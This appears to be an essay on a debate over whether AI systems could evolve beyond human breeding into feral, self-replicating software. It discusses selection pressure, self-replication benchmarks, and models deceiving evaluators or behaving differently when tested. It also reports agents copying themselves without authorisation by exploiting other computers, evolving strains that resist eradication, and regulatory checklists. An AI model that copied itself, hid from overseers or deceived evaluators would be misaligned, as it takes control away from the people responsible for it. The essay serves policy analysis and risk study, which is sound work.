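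Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dog breeds through their own choices, without a central plan and often without thinking about breeding. He adds that differences in selectors' tastes, which produced both the poodle and the husky, also make it less likely that one type of AI will take over.

He is right when users' opposing tastes cancel out, as in the earlier example of the three models. If half of the users prefer docile models and the other half prefer the opposite, each model has 4 successors in total, and average docility stays at 0.5. But if nearly everyone dislikes a model that refuses requests, their tastes don't cancel out, and variants that seldom refuse will spread everywhere, even though each user is thinking only of his own work.

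People still select which open-weight models spread, and this selection does not reward a model for copying itself. It is also hard to reverse, because nobody can change the preferences of everyone who has downloaded a model the way a kennel club can change its breeding standard. People as a whole may control the reproduction of open-weight models even though no particular person or government does.

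### Breeding for ability

Farmers have bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait makes a species harder to control. AI developers select for cognitive ability. Müller and colleagues think this is different because people keep control of animals by being more intelligent than them, and selecting for intelligence reduces that advantage.

Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer. For decades, people have selected chess programs for ability, and programs that can beat any grandmaster are no harder to control than earlier ones. He argues that a desire to dominate arises only if somebody programs it in or thousands of generations of blind selection produce it.

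Chess is a weak test of the biologists' point, because skill at chess doesn't help a program get out of a computer. Developers now select agents for their ability to find faults in software, work around obstacles and persuade people to cooperate. These skills would also help an agent get around a restriction that kept it from finishing a task, so it would be harder to stop even if it had no wish to escape.

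It would also help if developers selected for docility as well as ability, as people did with sheepdogs, which are clever and fast but lie down when the shepherd tells them to. Boudry thinks companies, customers and regulators already press for this. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who says newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as people intend, and that competition has encouraged companies to build better alignment tools. The scores are good evidence only about the behavior the tests measure.

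### Judging by behaviour

Boudry condensed his objections into a comment for *PNAS*, which said that the article overstated how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), published in July, argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

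Testing can miss a rare failure that will happen many times a day once a model is widely used. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. If its developers test it on 1,000 tasks, there is about a 90 per cent chance that they will see nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times each day.

Boudry responds that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years, people selected dogs by their looks and behavior without knowing about genes. This sometimes went wrong, as with the potato varieties he and Friederich mention, which became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. But a fault in an AI model could harm more people than a poisonous potato crop, because other farmers grow other varieties, while a company may run millions of copies of the same model.

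AI may also behave differently when people are testing it. Boudry and Friederich accept that a system that knew how people would judge it might hide its selfishness, but they call this argument circular because the system would already have to be selfish to have anything to hide. But the Avida programs in Ofria's tests had no intentions, and they still evolved to copy themselves slowly only while being tested.

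Training can favor misleading answers even if the model has no interest in the result. Hendrycks points out that developers reward models for answers that people think are right, which are not always right. If an answer that only sounds helpful gets a high rating, training makes such answers more likely, and a company may keep the version of the model that gives them. So Boudry is too quick when he also argues that a language model gains nothing by deceiving its users because its spread doesn't depend on whether they believe it.

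Developers retrain models that they catch deceiving people, and Boudry expects this to select against deception. It does so for the deception that developers notice, but if they miss some, the resulting model may deceive people less often and more convincingly. To find out, researchers would have to test the model with methods that weren't used in training, or examine its internal workings.

### Antibiotics and computer viruses

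If AI went feral, attempts to destroy it might breed strains that are harder to destroy. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. They conclude that people must have complete control over how AI reproduces.

Suppose a million copies of a feral program are running on the internet, along with 100 copies of a variant that is harder to find. Each time defenders sweep the internet, they delete 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the variant copies. After three sweeps, about one ordinary copy and a dozen variant copies remain. If those survivors multiply, nearly all of their descendants will be copies of the variant.

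But the defenders have also reduced a million copies to about 13, and a few more sweeps might eliminate them. That depends on how fast the program copies itself. The resistant copies spread if their number more than doubles between sweeps and die out if it grows by less than that. Imperfect control selects for resistance, as the biologists say, but it doesn't necessarily fail.

Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate and expects a long arms race. He cites computer viruses as a precedent. Some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have kept up for decades, and no virus has caused a truly catastrophic outcome. He thinks obedient AI would help hunt down feral AI.

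Computer viruses show that programs can copy themselves, but they are a poor precedent for programs that evolve. Boudry and Friederich note that most viruses have no source of mutation. When a virus gains a new ability, a person has usually written it. An AI agent that escaped human control and could write software might give itself new abilities, so defenders would have to keep up with changes made by the program as well as by its author.

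Boudry also takes reassurance from the fact that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has probably driven dozens of species to extinction, partly because it also lives on species that tolerate it and so survives when a vulnerable host disappears. Feral AI would depend on people to run power stations and replace broken chips, which should limit the damage it could do without destroying itself. That protection would weaken if machines took over those jobs. Müller and colleagues also warn that an efficient replicator could take resources people need, which could do great harm long before humans went extinct.

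### Can AI systems copy themselves?

An AI system cannot evolve on its own unless it can copy itself. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* holds that computers cannot evolve into humans' successors unless they learn to replicate themselves completely, without human intervention. No AI system comes close to meeting this demanding standard, which would require it to make its own chips and power supply. But a flu virus evolves by copying itself in cells it didn't make, and software could likewise evolve by copying itself onto machines that people had built, so long as people didn't stop it.

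In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models can copy themselves. The tests cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping that copy running. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 when only the hardest versions were counted. It could rent computers and write programs that spread, but it had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat.

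In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since. But the tests mostly measure the steps of self-replication separately. If copying required four steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, an agent with one try at each would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time.

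Müller and colleagues consider the evidence more alarming. They cite a 2025 study by Xudong Pan and colleagues, who reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could replicate themselves, in some cases without explicit instructions. They also cite a 2026 study in which models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These results make it hard to argue that present AI systems cannot copy themselves.

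AI systems can still copy themselves much more easily in a test than in the world. In a test, researchers supply the computers and often put the weights within reach, and no security team is looking for them. The strongest models' weights are enormous files that companies guard, and they run only on expensive hardware whose owner would probably notice the loss. Anyone can download a small open-weight model, and it may run on a personal computer, but it is less able to find new machines and stay hidden, a gap that better small models would narrow.

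AI agents that copy themselves would also need to vary in order to evolve, because selection requires differences between copies. That variation would probably come from agents rewriting their own instructions. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory as it works. If such an agent copied itself with its revisions, its descendants would inherit them.

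### How we would know that control had lapsed

Everyone in this dispute thinks AI would be dangerous if left to copy itself and compete without supervision. Boudry supports the biologists' call to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but expects someone to release one eventually, by accident or on purpose. He disagrees with them about how close that danger is. In their article, the biologists asked whether we are approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had long evolved in wild animals, whereas people have controlled the breeding of AI throughout its history. The biologists replied that they had instead meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated them.

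Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle and want policy to address the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that forgoing a technology can do harm too, and blames such caution for deaths from the coal that countries burned instead of using nuclear power. Both arguments have some force, but a ban on releasing self-replicating agents would give up very little, since hardly anyone needs them. Boudry's argument matters much more for open-weight models, which many people use and nobody can withdraw.

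Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, who wrote to *PNAS* about the article, want regulators to look for five things in any system of agents:

- it can start new copies or instances without a person
- changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- it has some way of producing such changes
- something, such as a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid detection, favours some versions over others
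- it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers

This checklist is useful for spotting a system that could start to evolve, but it doesn't distinguish breeding from ferality. The Darwin Gödel Machine has at least the middle three features, and people remain in charge of it. An agent's escape isn't enough to show ferality either. One of Boudry's readers took the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that the boundary had collapsed, but OpenAI had started those agents, and an agent can escape without going on to reproduce outside human control.

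Rana and Singh also propose that developers record each agent's ancestry and sign every variant they approve. The first real sign of lost control would be a working agent that another agent had copied without any person's permission, and that was making further copies itself. Investigators could use the records to recognise such an agent, and its developers might still be able to find every copy. But if they withdrew the original and its altered descendants kept multiplying, with the variants that copied best becoming more common, people would no longer be choosing which AI systems reproduced.
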